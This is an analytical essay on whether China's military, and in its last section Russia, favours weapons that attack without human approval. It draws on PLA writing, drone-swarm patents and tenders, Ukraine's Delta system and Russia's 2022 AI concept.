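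In practice the gain would be smaller, because operators tend to trust the software and then repeat its mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that Chinese scholars have a related worry, that AI will make errors no human would make and that users may overlook them because they are hard to imagine.

Better performance justifies unsupervised attack only if waiting for a person does more harm than the person's review does good, counting both their mistakes and their corrections. This is often true when a missile arrives in fifteen seconds. It is much less obvious for a munition that can circle for twenty minutes, because a ten-second check makes almost no difference as long as the link works. The argument from speed therefore fits the defensive examples of Yuan and his colleagues better than it fits a drone hunting vehicles.

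Chinese authors who share this belief about speed reach different conclusions. Dong Jianmin, writing in China National Defense Daily in 2019, agreed with Yuan's group that the human brain can't keep up with the flood of battlefield information. But he proposed a decision-support system that would prompt commanders to decide in time, using the latest analysis, rather than one that would decide for them.

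### What the engineers leave out

In the most recent of the large surveys, a RAND study, Wang and colleagues found plenty of Chinese writing about scarce data, weak algorithms, commanders who don't understand AI, hacking, enemy deception and systems that invent false information. They found little about the spread of weapons of mass destruction, political instability, AI that acts beyond human control, or escalation. Takagi had found military writers discussing the last two at length. The RAND study therefore differs from Takagi on those two risks, but it doesn't claim that the PLA largely ignores the known risks of AI.

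The two studies drew on different material, and so did CNA's:

| Study | Material | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Pollpeter and Kerrigan | 52 articles by Chinese authors on intelligentized warfare | October 2017 to December 2020 |
| Takagi | All of PLA Daily's articles on military theory, about 370, of which 132 discussed AI | January to December 2023 |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 articles, from 16 mostly technical journals and from the news media | January 2024 to July 2025 |

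The journals in the RAND sample include *Tactical Missile Technology*, *Control Theory and Applications* and *Acta Armamentarii*. An engineer writing about how to keep drones in formation is unlikely to discuss unintended escalation. Warnings about it would more likely appear in PLA Daily, where military theorists write about how wars start and spread. Wang and colleagues also read news articles, but only those they found by keyword, and for many journal articles they had only an abstract or a summary. They could easily have missed a warning in the closing paragraphs.

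A change of opinion between 2023 and 2025 could also explain part of the difference. The December 2024 article counts against this, since it falls in the middle of RAND's period and deals with human control throughout. Wang and colleagues don't claim to know why the subjects are missing, but suggest that PLA researchers may lack interest or underestimate the risks, may discuss them only in classified journals, or may leave them to civilian specialists. The RAND study shows that technical authors seldom discuss uncontrolled AI in public, which matters because engineers decide what the software does when it gets no answer. The study doesn't show that the PLA is unaware of the problem.

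Even the sources RAND cites include exceptions. Three researchers at the National University of Defense Technology predicted that clusters of unmanned systems would increasingly become "main actors" in war, but warned in the same article that widespread autonomous weapons would make it easier to start a military intervention abroad. Their example was "an individual hegemonic country", meaning the United States. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argued more generally that because an AI model cannot take responsibility for actions, its users must understand its limits and establish clear accountability.

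The engineers do write about the kill chain, and much of what they write is less alarming than it sounds. In January 2025 two writers from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command described a new way of assigning strikes, which they compared to dispatching orders. Their forces would issue a list of targets in real time. A decision-support system would then compare the available weapons and the damage each could do, assign the strikes and finish by "autonomously closing the kill chain". The software chooses the weapon, much as a taxi service automatically sends the most suitable car, but the target is already on the list. The phrase about closing the kill chain could apply whether a person compiled that list or sensors and software did, and in the second case perhaps nobody has chosen the target.

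Research on targeting is similarly ambiguous. Wang and colleagues list work on terminal guidance, missile trajectories and keeping a target within a sensor's field of view, all of which help a weapon hit a target that an operator may have chosen. Chinese researchers also put much effort into communication, for example by increasing bandwidth, cutting delays, detecting interference and reducing the effects of a broken connection. This is only weak evidence that the PLA wants to keep a link between drones and their operators. Such a link would be less useful if the drones were meant to fight alone, but drones in a swarm also need to communicate with each other.

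Wang and colleagues infer from the range of swarm missions under study that the PLA expects battles between swarms, which would need drones that coordinate "without continuous human oversight". But a swarm could fly and share out tasks without continuous oversight while still needing human approval to attack. In PLA publications, they found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up decisions or let swarms work together, and no evidence of concrete applications. They did find many practical examples in logistics, such as automated warehouses. The PLA may be more willing to publicise its work on logistics than on weapons, so patents and tenders are a better place to look for what it is trying to obtain.

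Wang and colleagues also doubted that the technology was ready. They judged AI well suited to finding and classifying targets, and to some clear-cut decisions to fire. For complex tactical decisions, they thought it lacked a reliable model of how the world works and would have to improve greatly before it could replace people. They were assessing AI as of late 2025, and their assessment may soon be out of date. If it was right at the time, some of the Chinese writers who put humans in charge of final decisions may have done so because of the technology's limits, and could change their minds as it improves.

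Wang and colleagues also found no PLA article or report in the RAND sample specifically about developing "politically reliable" AI, although civilian departments had regulated what AI may generate and penalised output that damages the PLA's image. They suggest that the PLA may assume any AI it uses already meets the Chinese Communist Party's political requirements, and they say that nobody has yet established whether this assumption is sound. It is surprising to leave the assumption unexamined, because the PLA's first duty is to the Party.

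## Party control of the Chinese army: a reason for more autonomy or for less

The Chinese Communist Party distrusts junior officers who act on their own judgment, and this could lead it to want more autonomous weapons or fewer. Machines might appeal to the Party because they carry out central orders and could make up for commanders who have never been in combat. But the Party may not want to leave decisions to software it cannot inspect, since it won't leave them to junior officers.

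### Commanders, commissars and the "five incapables"

A military commander and a political commissar, who represents the Party, share responsibility for a PLA unit, and a Party committee inside the unit oversees major decisions. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study of the PLA's weaknesses, says that Party leaders value this arrangement because it reinforces their control, but that it could cause confusion in combat and limit initiative. A single drone strike is hardly a major decision, so the committee presumably matters more when a unit settles its standing rules, such as whether a munition may attack without human approval after losing contact with its operator.

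Loyalty has become more important since Xi began removing the army's senior leaders. Lim (2026) points out in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that only two of the Central Military Commission's seven members remain: Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. The Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported in *解放军报：确保枪杆子始终掌握在对中共忠诚可靠者手中* that the commission issued new measures in December 2026 to promote officers who are loyal to the Party.

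The leadership also doubts its officers' competence. The Chinese military press uses the slogan "five incapables" for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand what their superiors intend, decide on a course of action, deploy their troops or handle the unexpected, all of which a captain must be able to do after losing contact with headquarters.

The official remedy has been more realistic training. For *中國大陸解放軍空軍實戰化訓練觀察與研究*, Hsiao (蕭), a lieutenant colonel in Taiwan's air force, searched the PLA's website in April 2024 for headlines about such training and got 1,991 results.

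### Machines in place of weak officers

Sam Bresnick and two colleagues at CSET argued in Foreign Affairs in March 2026 that the Party may turn to AI instead. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, they believe China's leaders distrust their own chain of command and fear being overwhelmed in a fast-moving conflict. AI would anticipate the enemy's moves and compensate for the PLA's limited combat experience.

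These are decision-support systems, so a person may still approve every attack. The Party would prefer weapons that act alone only if it saw the lieutenant's approval itself as the problem. It might, because a lieutenant, unlike a munition, can hesitate or refuse an order. But none of the 52 articles Pollpeter and Kerrigan sampled proposed AI as a remedy for weak officers. Lim searched about 57,000 PLA Daily articles on AI, command or Party control, published between 2018 and mid-2026, and found almost no support for replacing commanders. A taboo on criticising officers can hardly explain this, because the Chinese military press complains openly about officers who cannot command.

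Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) argues instead that PLA writings often treat AI as a quick way to make up for the lack of combat experience. The two readings are compatible if Chinese authors want software to give commanders advice and practice. PLA officers and soldiers already use AI to simulate battlefields and model enemy behaviour, and both uses leave decisions to people.

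Lim also counted 45 PLA Daily articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025 that explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander. The number of articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so the share that made this point rose only slightly. Lim counted by keyword, so the totals could include articles about headquarters software as well as articles about drones. The newspaper also describes commanders who delegate limited autonomy and keep the authority to intervene, an arrangement known as a human on the loop.

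Some of the Party's problems with its officers would also affect headquarters software. At the end of 2025 the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary rules warning against "fabricated training results". Lim argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear will report what the leadership wants to hear, and that AI trained on their reports will repeat the falsehoods. He expects much less damage to target recognition, which relies mainly on sensor data. If he is right, distrust of officers makes AI a poor replacement for staff officers but has little effect on its suitability to replace drone operators.

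That distinction may be too simple. Jones and colleagues list defective weapons and poor quality control among the possible effects of corruption in China's arms industry. A company that cheats on quality could also cheat on tests of whether its software can tell a tank from an excavator.

### Software the Party cannot inspect

Xi is hardly opposed to military AI in general, since he devoted a Politburo session to an intelligent military in July 2026. But Chinese specialists have given him reasons to be careful with it. In an earlier CSET study, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA-affiliated authors wrote 20 of the 59, and defence-industry engineers or researchers wrote another 16.

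Many of these experts feared that AI that was not trustworthy enough could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or attack China's own forces. They also worried about how the PLA collects, manages and analyses its data, its sensors, and weak standards and testing. These concerns favour keeping a person in the loop, because an army with poor data and tests has little basis for deciding when a weapon is reliable enough to attack alone.

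However, the experts were not confident that the PLA could keep its networks secure and its links working in an intense conflict. This is a reason for more autonomy, because no officer at headquarters can approve an attack once a link fails.

Bresnick doesn't claim that the authors have influence inside the PLA, and many of them don't belong to it. Their complaints about unreliable systems are at least four years old, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

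More fundamentally, the Party may not treat software as it treats officers. It fears that officers will be disloyal, corrupt or incompetent. Software has no career or factional ties, so the main worry is that it will make mistakes or that an enemy will tamper with it. Engineers can test a program in ten thousand simulated attacks before installing it on every drone, but nobody can test an officer that thoroughly. They still can't trace a neural network's reasoning line by line, and it may fail in circumstances they did not think to test. The Party could nevertheless decide that a well-tested machine is safer than an officer, especially for a narrow task.

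### Ukraine's Delta in PLA Daily

Some Chinese officers want to deal with slow approval by trusting people more. Since 30 July 2026, PLA Daily has published at least four articles about giving frontline commanders more freedom to act without waiting for orders, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026), which draws partly on a South China Morning Post report. The July article called mission command the basic mode of operations for dispersed forces. Mission command means a superior sets the objective and leaves the method to the subordinate.

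On 2 November Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu of the Air Force Research Institute used Ukraine's Delta system as their example. Radio Svoboda's *Враг на ладони. Как цифровизация и ИИ изменили войну в Украине* describes its main parts. One is a live map of Ukrainian and Russian positions, and another collects video from Ukrainian drones and analyses it with AI. A third distributes targets among neighbouring units so that they don't waste strikes on something already hit, and a fourth tracks each drone crew's equipment, launch point, route and task. Even junior commanders can use Delta, with some restrictions.

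*Hé lộ vũ khí uy lực nhất của Ukraine*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, describes how the system handles one target. In an underground command post, a frame on a screen turns red to mark a running Russian soldier. A duty officer enters the coordinates, and a diamond appears on the map for every unit nearby. Within minutes, three attack drones are on their way. The first misses, so the officer sends the location and the video of the strike to drone teams from two other units.

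In this sequence the software flags the soldier, but the officer decides to pursue him. Delta shortens the time between seeing a target and striking it by sharing information, not by letting a drone choose what to strike. RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare* likewise attributes Ukraine's gains less to AI than to integrating systems and data under strong authority.

Ukrainian forces recorded more than 200,000 drone strikes in the Delta combat system in June 2026, or over 6,600 a day, according to UA.News' *乌克兰将向德国开放DELTA作战数字系统的访问权限*. If a senior officer spent five minutes approving each strike, about 23 officers would have to be working at any given moment, which a large army could easily manage. But the delay would be a problem when the target is a running soldier, who would have moved before the officer approved the strike.

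Xu and Feng wrote that troops using Delta may strike without asking again if they received the authority beforehand and the target is inside their assigned area. Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin made a similar proposal on 18 October. They complained that forces in recent wars had missed opportunities by having to seek approval level by level. Under their scheme, a frontline unit's authority would widen automatically when a sudden threat appeared and narrow again afterwards. They added that large, fixed headquarters are easy to find and destroy, and that a unit that already holds authority can keep fighting without one.

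The Chinese original of the October article appears to be PLA Daily's *善于向“柔性指挥”要战斗力* (2026), roughly "Getting Combat Power from Flexible Command". Its summary recommends "dynamic authorisation", but only if the army keeps centralised, unified command. Shi and Zhao divide authority between the levels of war much as the popular claim does, reserving campaigns and strategy for central control, but they give tactical decisions to officers.

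DroneXL notes that American analysts doubt the Party will let officers decide for themselves. RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future …* (2026) describes a basic conflict between mission command and Beijing's preference for centralised political control. In *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research organisation in Washington, adds that the PLA's culture discourages innovation and departures from high-level directives.

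The doubts are reasonable, but the articles in PLA Daily aren't dissent. *The Transformation of the Chinese People’s Liberation Army into a ‘World-class Military’* (Wirth, 2025) says that Chinese military doctrine already prescribes mission command, and that Xi's centralisation and strict Party discipline run counter to it. Another PLA Daily article, *辩证看待精确指挥，探讨其内涵特点与实践路径* (Zhu and Cai [朱 and 蔡], 2026), warns commanders not to use better information to interfere in details and stifle their subordinates. The warning makes sense only if better information tempts commanders to do so. A system like Delta could therefore strengthen central control in China, because it lets generals watch the captains who use it to find targets.

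The articles on delegation also imply, though this may be unintended, that software in an autonomous weapon can check a superior's permission as well as a captain can. The permission must first be written as a rule about areas and conditions, as it was for the jammed munition in the earlier example.

### Working links and broken links

The competing expectations can be set out as predictions about how PLA units would behave:

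| What the Party does | In an exercise with working links | When communications fail in war |
|---|---|---|
| Uses machines in place of weak officers | Junior officers follow the software's proposals with little discretion | Weapons continue to attack within preset limits |
| Refuses to delegate to software | Officers send the software's proposals up for approval | Weapons hold fire and units wait for orders |
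| Delegates to officers | Officers strike in their area without asking again | Officers on the spot decide |

The first two rows would be hard to tell apart in ordinary exercises. In both, a lieutenant does what he is told, and an observer may not know whether a general or a program made the decision. Published accounts of exercises are also doubtful evidence when the leadership itself complains about fabricated results. A better test would be an exercise in which jammers cut the links to armed drones and observers could see whether the drones aborted their attacks.

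An experiment described in PLA Daily resembles the third row. In *作战指挥席迎来“军士模块长”*, Li Feng (李, 2026) reported in June that an air force missile regiment in the Central Theater Command had made sergeants the leaders of small "modules". Battalion and company commanders set the main task and let the sergeants decide matters such as moving the convoy, camouflaging the position and packing up equipment. The examples do not include opening fire. One sergeant, Qin Jinchuan, drew up a first movement plan that neglected concealment, emergencies and ammunition, and his superiors vetoed it on the spot. The regiment tackled slow decisions by training people, but the army is probably still some way from letting sergeants choose targets, since it only recently let them decide how to hide a launcher.

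In a war with the United States, the PLA should expect its communications to fail. Jones and colleagues recommend attacking Chinese military networks aggressively, partly to create uncertainty about command and increase tension between commanders and commissars. They also expect the PLA to struggle with targets it has not planned for. A drone that finds vehicles by itself would help with such targets, and it would keep working after the network went down.

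The Party's distrust of junior officers is a reason not to let them decide what a weapon does when it loses its link. Whether the weapon should then wait or attack depends on which mistake the Party fears more. If a drone loses its link near an American destroyer during a crisis, an unwanted attack could start a war, and a Party that insists on controlling such decisions would want the drone to turn back. If the drone loses its link over a beach in Taiwan after a landing has begun, turning back could get Chinese soldiers killed, and the Party has already made the political decision to fight.

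The Party could have the drone behave differently in the two cases and control both. Its leaders would set the area, the targets and the response to a lost link before launch, so junior officers would not need to use their own judgment. Strict political control is therefore compatible with a drone that acts without human control after launch, provided that the leaders trust the software to stay within those limits.

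## Chinese drone swarms and armed robots: what patents, tenders and displays show

The Party's leaders could decide before launch what a single drone does when its link fails. With a swarm, they might have to decide much more in advance, even if the link works, because dozens of drones may find targets at the same time. China is putting a lot of effort into swarms. Its patents, tenders and displays include much more about what the drones should be able to do than about who approves an attack.

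### One operator and 48 drones

One truck of a Chinese system called Swarm 1 can launch 48 drones. Suppose that each drone reports a possible target every two minutes, and that an operator needs ten seconds to study the picture. The drones then send 24 pictures a minute, which leaves a single operator two and a half seconds for each. Larger swarms make this worse:

| Drones in the air | Pictures per minute | Time per picture for one operator | Operators needed for a ten-second look |
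|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 24 | 2.5 seconds | 4 |
| 96 | 48 | 1.25 seconds | 8 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.6 seconds | 17 |

These rates are hypothetical, but at any rate of reporting the work grows in proportion to the number of drones.

The last column shows that people could still approve each attack. Four people per truck would be enough, and an army that insisted on human approval could provide them. It would also need radio links that can carry 24 pictures a minute through enemy jamming, which are probably harder to provide.

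Software could reduce the work. If all 48 drones are looking at the same six tanks, and the software recognises the duplicates, the operator has only six decisions to make, which take a minute. If the targets are fixed, such as radar stations, officers can approve every one of them the evening before. The strain comes when a swarm searches for things that move. In that case commanders are likely to stop approving individual attacks and to choose only the mission, the area and the type of target. That leaves a human on the loop at best. (A swarm that somebody can recall would fall outside the definition of a banned weapon that China has proposed at the United Nations.)

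Chinese state media often report how many drones one person can control. According to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), the state broadcaster CCTV showed a test by the National University of Defense Technology in which a single soldier controlled more than 200. CCTV+'s *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) reports a figure of 96 for a newer system, whose drones share information, adjust their positions and avoid collisions by themselves. These figures measure how many aircraft one person can keep flying together, but not whether a person chooses the targets. An operator would be controlling the same number of drones whether they were sent to coordinates a general had already approved or told to find tanks themselves.

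### The patents and the hawks

Much of what outsiders know about the research comes from *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes*, a January 2026 Wall Street Journal review of patents, tenders and papers. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, the newspaper counted at least 930 patent applications related to swarm intelligence that Chinese defence contractors, military institutes and universities with military ties had published since the beginning of 2022. It counted about 60 in the United States over the same period, at least 10 of them filed by Chinese organisations.

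Differences in filing habits probably don't explain all of the fifteen-to-one gap. But an invention described in a patent application may never be built. Neither total includes secret inventions, and "swarm intelligence" covers methods for keeping drones in formation. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute also surveyed Chinese patents for clues to how the PLA would use swarms, and noted that China had released no plans for a swarm doctrine.

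Engineers at Beihang University, one of China's leading military-linked universities, received a patent for the best-known of these inventions in April 2024. They trained defending drones to single out the most vulnerable attacker, as hawks do, and attacking drones to dodge like doves. In a five-against-five contest, the defenders destroyed all the attackers in 5.3 seconds.

This was almost certainly a simulation, not a flight test. The Wall Street Journal first calls it a test but later a simulation, and says the engineers needed a way to simulate clashes between swarms. The underlying paper is probably *Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Target Defense* (2023), also from Beihang, whose abstract mentions comparative experiments but no flights. The researchers let each simulated drone move along three axes and turn about all three, as a real aircraft can. They compared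 their tactics with rival methods by how often the defenders won, how many attackers they caught and how long it took.

Justin Bradley, an American specialist in autonomous systems, told The Wall Street Journal that this modelling was more realistic than in other animal-inspired work, though he considered the advance relatively minor. Duan Haibin, who led the simulation, has also tested such ideas outdoors with real drones. *Flight Verification of Multiple UAVs Collaborative Air Combat Imitating the Intelligent Behavior* (Duan, Huo and Fan, 2018) reports flights using a method modelled on Harris's hawks, which hunt in groups. Those flights were a separate experiment, and the 5.3-second result comes only from the simulation.

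At about one kill per second, no operator could have approved each of the hawks' attacks. But every dove was an enemy, so the hawks only had to select which one to attack first. This made their task easy in the respect that matters most for human control. A munition that hunts vehicles has to determine whether the shape under the trees is a target at all, and the simulation contained no civilian vehicles, such as excavators, that could be mistaken for one. The hawks were also defending against incoming aircraft, and many armies already let machines react to those by themselves.

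A more recent paper is closer to what Western officials fear. According to DroneXL (2026), a team at Northwestern Polytechnical University designed a swarm to keep hunting after an enemy has jammed its radios and blinded its cameras. The team published its method in May 2026 in China's leading aeronautics journal and claimed a 100% kill rate, again in simulation. DroneXL reasonably advised heavy scepticism, since a perfect score may only mean that the simulated enemy was weak. Still, the team chose to work on a swarm meant to hunt without contact with its operator.

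Real swarms may not be able to do this yet. Bradley explained that drones can't see well enough to locate one another, so they rely almost entirely on radio messages. Jamming that cuts off the operator could therefore also cut the drones off from one another, leaving 48 munitions unable to coordinate their targets. AI could help them track one another by sight, but he warned that the whole drone won't necessarily remain reliable once engineers add a learning system.

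### Swarm 1 and Atlas

Chinese state television released footage of Swarm 1 in 2024. It said that several trucks together can launch up to 200 fixed-wing drones, which then split into groups for reconnaissance, strikes and deception. According to DroneXL (2026), the researcher Xiang Xiaojia said that the drones in the university's 200-drone test use an "autonomous anti-jamming algorithm" and plan their own paths under interference. His claim is about autonomous flight and doesn't establish whether drones that lose contact with their operator may strike targets nobody has approved.

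The newer system, Atlas, uses a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, which also carries 48 drones. The EurAsian Times (2026) reports that state media presented Atlas on 25 March 2026 in a demonstration that ran from reconnaissance to precision strike, and that one command vehicle can control 96 drones. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* reports that the strike zone contained three similar-looking targets. The system allegedly identified the command vehicle among them by itself, opened its launcher and sent drones after it.

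This story comes from a film that state media made to impress people, so it is poor evidence of what the operator was doing. Taken literally, it describes software selecting a target with no human in the loop, which goes well beyond coordinated flight. But the operator may have confirmed the target on his screen before the launcher opened. The identification as described is also not very difficult. A system choosing at random would have found the command vehicle one time in three, and a wrong choice would have hit another target rather than civilians.

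The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) quotes engineers in a state television video about a 96-drone swarm from the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), whose logo was visible on the launch vehicle. The engineers claimed that the drones can complete the mission together "even with zero signal" and that they "operate entirely on their own without human controls".

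CCTV+ nevertheless describes a single operator controlling the same number of drones. Both descriptions can be true if the engineers meant that nobody steers the individual aircraft, or if the operator has control only while the signal lasts. In the second case, if "the mission" includes striking a target, no human controls the strike once a jammer cuts the link. That would match the popular claim about local combat, at least for jammed drones. However, the engineers were promoting a product, and such sources are no more reliable now than when Esper relied on them to speak of Chinese drones in 2020.

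### Jiutian and the robot wolves

According to the defence publisher Janes, the Jiutian is a large drone with a maximum take-off weight of 16 tonnes, of which 6 tonnes can be weapons or cargo, including swarms of small drones. CCTV announced its first flight on 11 December 2025 and broadcast film of it taking off, flying over the airbase and landing. The film does not show whether the Jiutian can release a swarm in combat or who would approve the swarm's attacks.

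Using a carrier of this kind involves at least two decisions: when to release the small drones and what they should attack. A person on the ground could easily make the first and leave the second to software. The carrier could also strengthen human control by circling out of the jammers' reach and using a powerful radio to relay pictures from the small drones to an operator and send approvals back. The announced weight and load fit both arrangements equally well.

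The "robot wolves" that the PLA paraded in Beijing in September 2025 are larger, armed versions of robot dogs. Their maker, the state-owned China South Industries Group, told state media that it was working on ways to link wolf packs with aerial swarms, for what it called "a new model of efficient collaborative combat". The machines could work together in this way whether or not human operators controlled their guns.

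*China's War Wolves* (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, suggests why an army would want such robots whether or not they need a human operator. A force that loses machines instead of soldiers can press on under fire and accept losses that would otherwise be hard to bear. A remotely operated robot offers the same advantage as an autonomous one, as long as the radio works. Armed robots at a parade are therefore good evidence that the PLA wants to keep its soldiers out of the line of fire, but much weaker evidence that it wants weapons that act without human control.

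### What the PLA asks companies for

One advantage of tenders over parades is that the PLA writes them for suppliers, not spectators. The largest public study of them is *China's Military AI Wish List* (CSET, 2026), for which Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA issued between January 2023 and December 2024. They used a language model to translate the requests into English, then read a large subset themselves and checked the Chinese originals.

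The study covers thousands of documents but relatively few about armed drones, which leaves important gaps on the question of human control. The sample includes no classified documents, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons systems in it. They left most requests for robotics and autonomous vehicles to later studies because this one deals with command, communications, sensors and targeting.

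The American military divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing the weapon and timing, engaging, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests concerned the first three steps, and a few concerned the last. One request was for better recognition of camouflaged people. Others were for help in distinguishing targets from background clutter for missiles, or in improving how torpedoes home in on a target, which is a form of terminal guidance.

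None of the requests that Probasco and colleagues describe specifies whether a person must approve an attack. Almost none cover the fourth and fifth steps, where that decision would fall. The PLA may leave those steps to people, or it may buy software for them through secret contracts with its established arms manufacturers. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because the PLA used these public requests largely to attract companies that had not worked with it before. The gap is therefore weak evidence that people will make the decision to attack.

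One PLA request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Other requests were for data transfer within mixed groups of uncrewed vehicles and for algorithms to counter jamming. The first request suggests that the PLA wants headquarters to direct the aircraft in flight, and perhaps to call them back. But headquarters might use the system only to assign areas and collect pictures, and a single operator would have little time to supervise each of 80 aircraft.

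Two other accounts of Chinese tenders are more suggestive of autonomy. The Foreign Affairs essay by the same three researchers draws on three years of requests and, as The Decoder summarises it, reports that the PLA is developing aerial swarms that can independently identify and track targets and coordinate attacks on them. Reuters (2025) found two dozen tenders and patents in which the military tried to enable drones to recognise and track targets and to work in formation "with little human intervention". Reuters also described a patent filing from Beihang that uses DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to improve a swarm's decisions against small drones and light aircraft.

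This is the strongest procurement evidence for the popular claim, because it combines recognition, tracking and attack in one system. But the drones may only be dividing up targets that a person has already approved. The phrase in the Reuters report refers to recognition and formation flying and doesn't mention permission to fire. Later accounts tend to be less precise. According to CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways*, an article in The Diplomat interpreted the PLA's programme as an attempt to delegate battlefield decisions to AI, "enabling strikes with minimal human oversight".

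### Whether quantity reveals a preference

Bresnick told The Wall Street Journal that a tender shows somebody in the PLA was interested in a system, but doesn't mean that the PLA has acquired it or ever will. His example, which he compared to a "fever dream", was a 2024 request for a mobile unit that would project AI-generated deepfake videos onto buildings by laser and blast people with sound loud enough to nearly rupture their eardrums. Most requests in the CSET study had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying out many ideas and expected some to fail.

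One can reply that the documents should be judged together. A single odd tender means little, but 930 patent applications and a steady stream of requests over several years are hard to dismiss as idle speculation. Official Chinese writing on human control is vague, and an army's spending may show priorities that its officials would rather not state.

The PLA clearly wants swarms. ISW notes that the PLA was investing heavily in swarming technology before the war in Ukraine, so its interest is not just a reaction to that war. The number of patents, tenders and displays reveals much less about whether the PLA would require human approval for attacks. An army would buy nearly the same things whether or not it required a person to approve every attack, because it would need drones that recognise tanks and avoid colliding with one another in either case.

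China's manufacturing capacity also gives its army a reason to favour swarms under almost any policy on human control. Chinese factories can make a million or more cheap, capable drones a year, by The Wall Street Journal's estimate, while American industry makes tens of thousands at several times the price. The Pentagon wants swarms as well. In 2015 one pilot at the Naval Postgraduate School in California controlled 50 drones, a record that a state-run Chinese company broke the following year.

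An army that favours weapons that act without human control would differ from one that doesn't mainly in whether it wants a drone to carry on or hold fire after losing contact with its operator. On this point, the evidence somewhat supports the popular claim that China favours such weapons. The team at Northwestern Polytechnical University designed its simulated swarm to carry on hunting, and the engineers on state television boasted that theirs would complete its mission with no signal. Sunny Cheung and other analysts told The Wall Street Journal that jamming in Ukraine had further convinced the PLA of the value of drones that carry out orders on their own.

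A simulation, a sales claim and some analysts' reading of the PLA weakly suggest that parts of the Chinese military establishment would accept attacks without human control once the link to the operator has failed. They give little reason to think that the PLA would prefer such attacks while the link works, and the request for control over 80 aircraft is slight evidence against that preference. A tender specifying what an armed drone must do after losing contact with its operator would be much better evidence, as would film of an exercise that included the operator's screen. If the PLA has published such a specification, the requests for robots and autonomous vehicles that Probasco and colleagues set aside are a likely place to find it.

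## Russia's 2022 concept and its military journals

Russia's Defence Ministry adopted a strategic document devoted to military AI in 2022. China had published no such document when Puranen and Kukkola (2025) compared the two countries' military writing in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*. The Russian document is the closest Russia has to an official rule on human control of AI weapons. One leading analyst has read it as a commitment to such control, though the commitment is probably weaker than it sounds.

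### A document known mostly by its title

The ministry adopted the document on 26 July 2022, five months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Its title, as translated in *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024), calls it a concept for how the country's armed forces will develop and use weapons that contain AI. Samuel Bendett, an American specialist in Russian military technology, wrote that report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington. Because the title covers use as well as development, the concept could in principle tell units what they may let a weapon do.

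Foreigners learned of the concept through diplomacy. Bendett's notes cite *Statement by Mr. Konstantin Vorontsov* (2022), apparently as a source for it. Vorontsov, a Russian diplomat, gave the speech to a United Nations committee in New York on 20 October 2022. According to Bendett, Russia made the document itself public at the UN in March 2023. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons met in Geneva from 6 to 10 March, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists one Russian working paper for the group's sessions that year, without giving its title. The paper may have been the concept or an extract from it.

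Bendett calls the concept one of several guiding roadmaps. The main one for military robots is a classified programme the ministry launched in 2014. *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* (Zysk, 2023) lists two more concepts from the same year, both about combat robots. A rule about what a crew may let its drone do on its own could be in any of these documents, or in a manual no foreigner has seen. Russia chose to show the 2022 concept to the UN, so it presumably contains what the government wanted other countries to read.

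In September 2022 the ministry opened a department to coordinate AI research and purchases. Defense News' *Russian defense plan kicks off separate AI development push* (August 2024) reported that a new ten-year defence plan had its own section on AI, and took this as a sign that Moscow was focusing on fielding autonomous weapons. That may be right, but the section could instead be about planning software or the analysis of drone video.

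### What "enshrines human control" means

Bendett (2023) gives the favourable reading in *Russian military debates AI development and use*. He wrote that the only public ministry document on AI across the armed forces had come out that March and "enshrines human control over many aspects" of AI's military use. He didn't name the document, but the date fits the concept.

People can control "many aspects", such as how engineers test a weapon, who may operate it and where it may fly, without approving its attacks. In the same article, Bendett also called a human in the loop the ministry's guiding approach to research and development, but he did not claim that the document enshrines a human in the loop.

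A paper on military AI that Russia sent to the UN in 2025 gives a better idea of what its government means by control. The paper cites the concept only by title, in a passage about respect for the laws of war. In it, Russia treats human control as an important constraint and recommends that "a human operator or the upper-level control system" be able to intervene and switch a weapon off. But it leaves the form of control to each state and accepts "means other than direct control". Its examples of control include limits on the types of target, the area and the duration of the mission.

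In the earlier example of the loitering munition, the version whose operator must approve each attack easily meets the Russian wording. The version with a ten-second countdown also meets it, since the operator can intervene. Nobody can switch off the jammed version, so it seems to fail the recommendation about intervention. Yet before launch, people limited its target type, area and time, and the Russian paper counts all of these limits as control. A government that wanted to defend the jammed munition's attack could quote the passage about limits and ignore the recommendation about intervention.

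The phrase about an upper-level control system may also permit weapons that act without human control, because such a system could be a computer. For example, a swarm's lead drone might be able to call off the others without human involvement.

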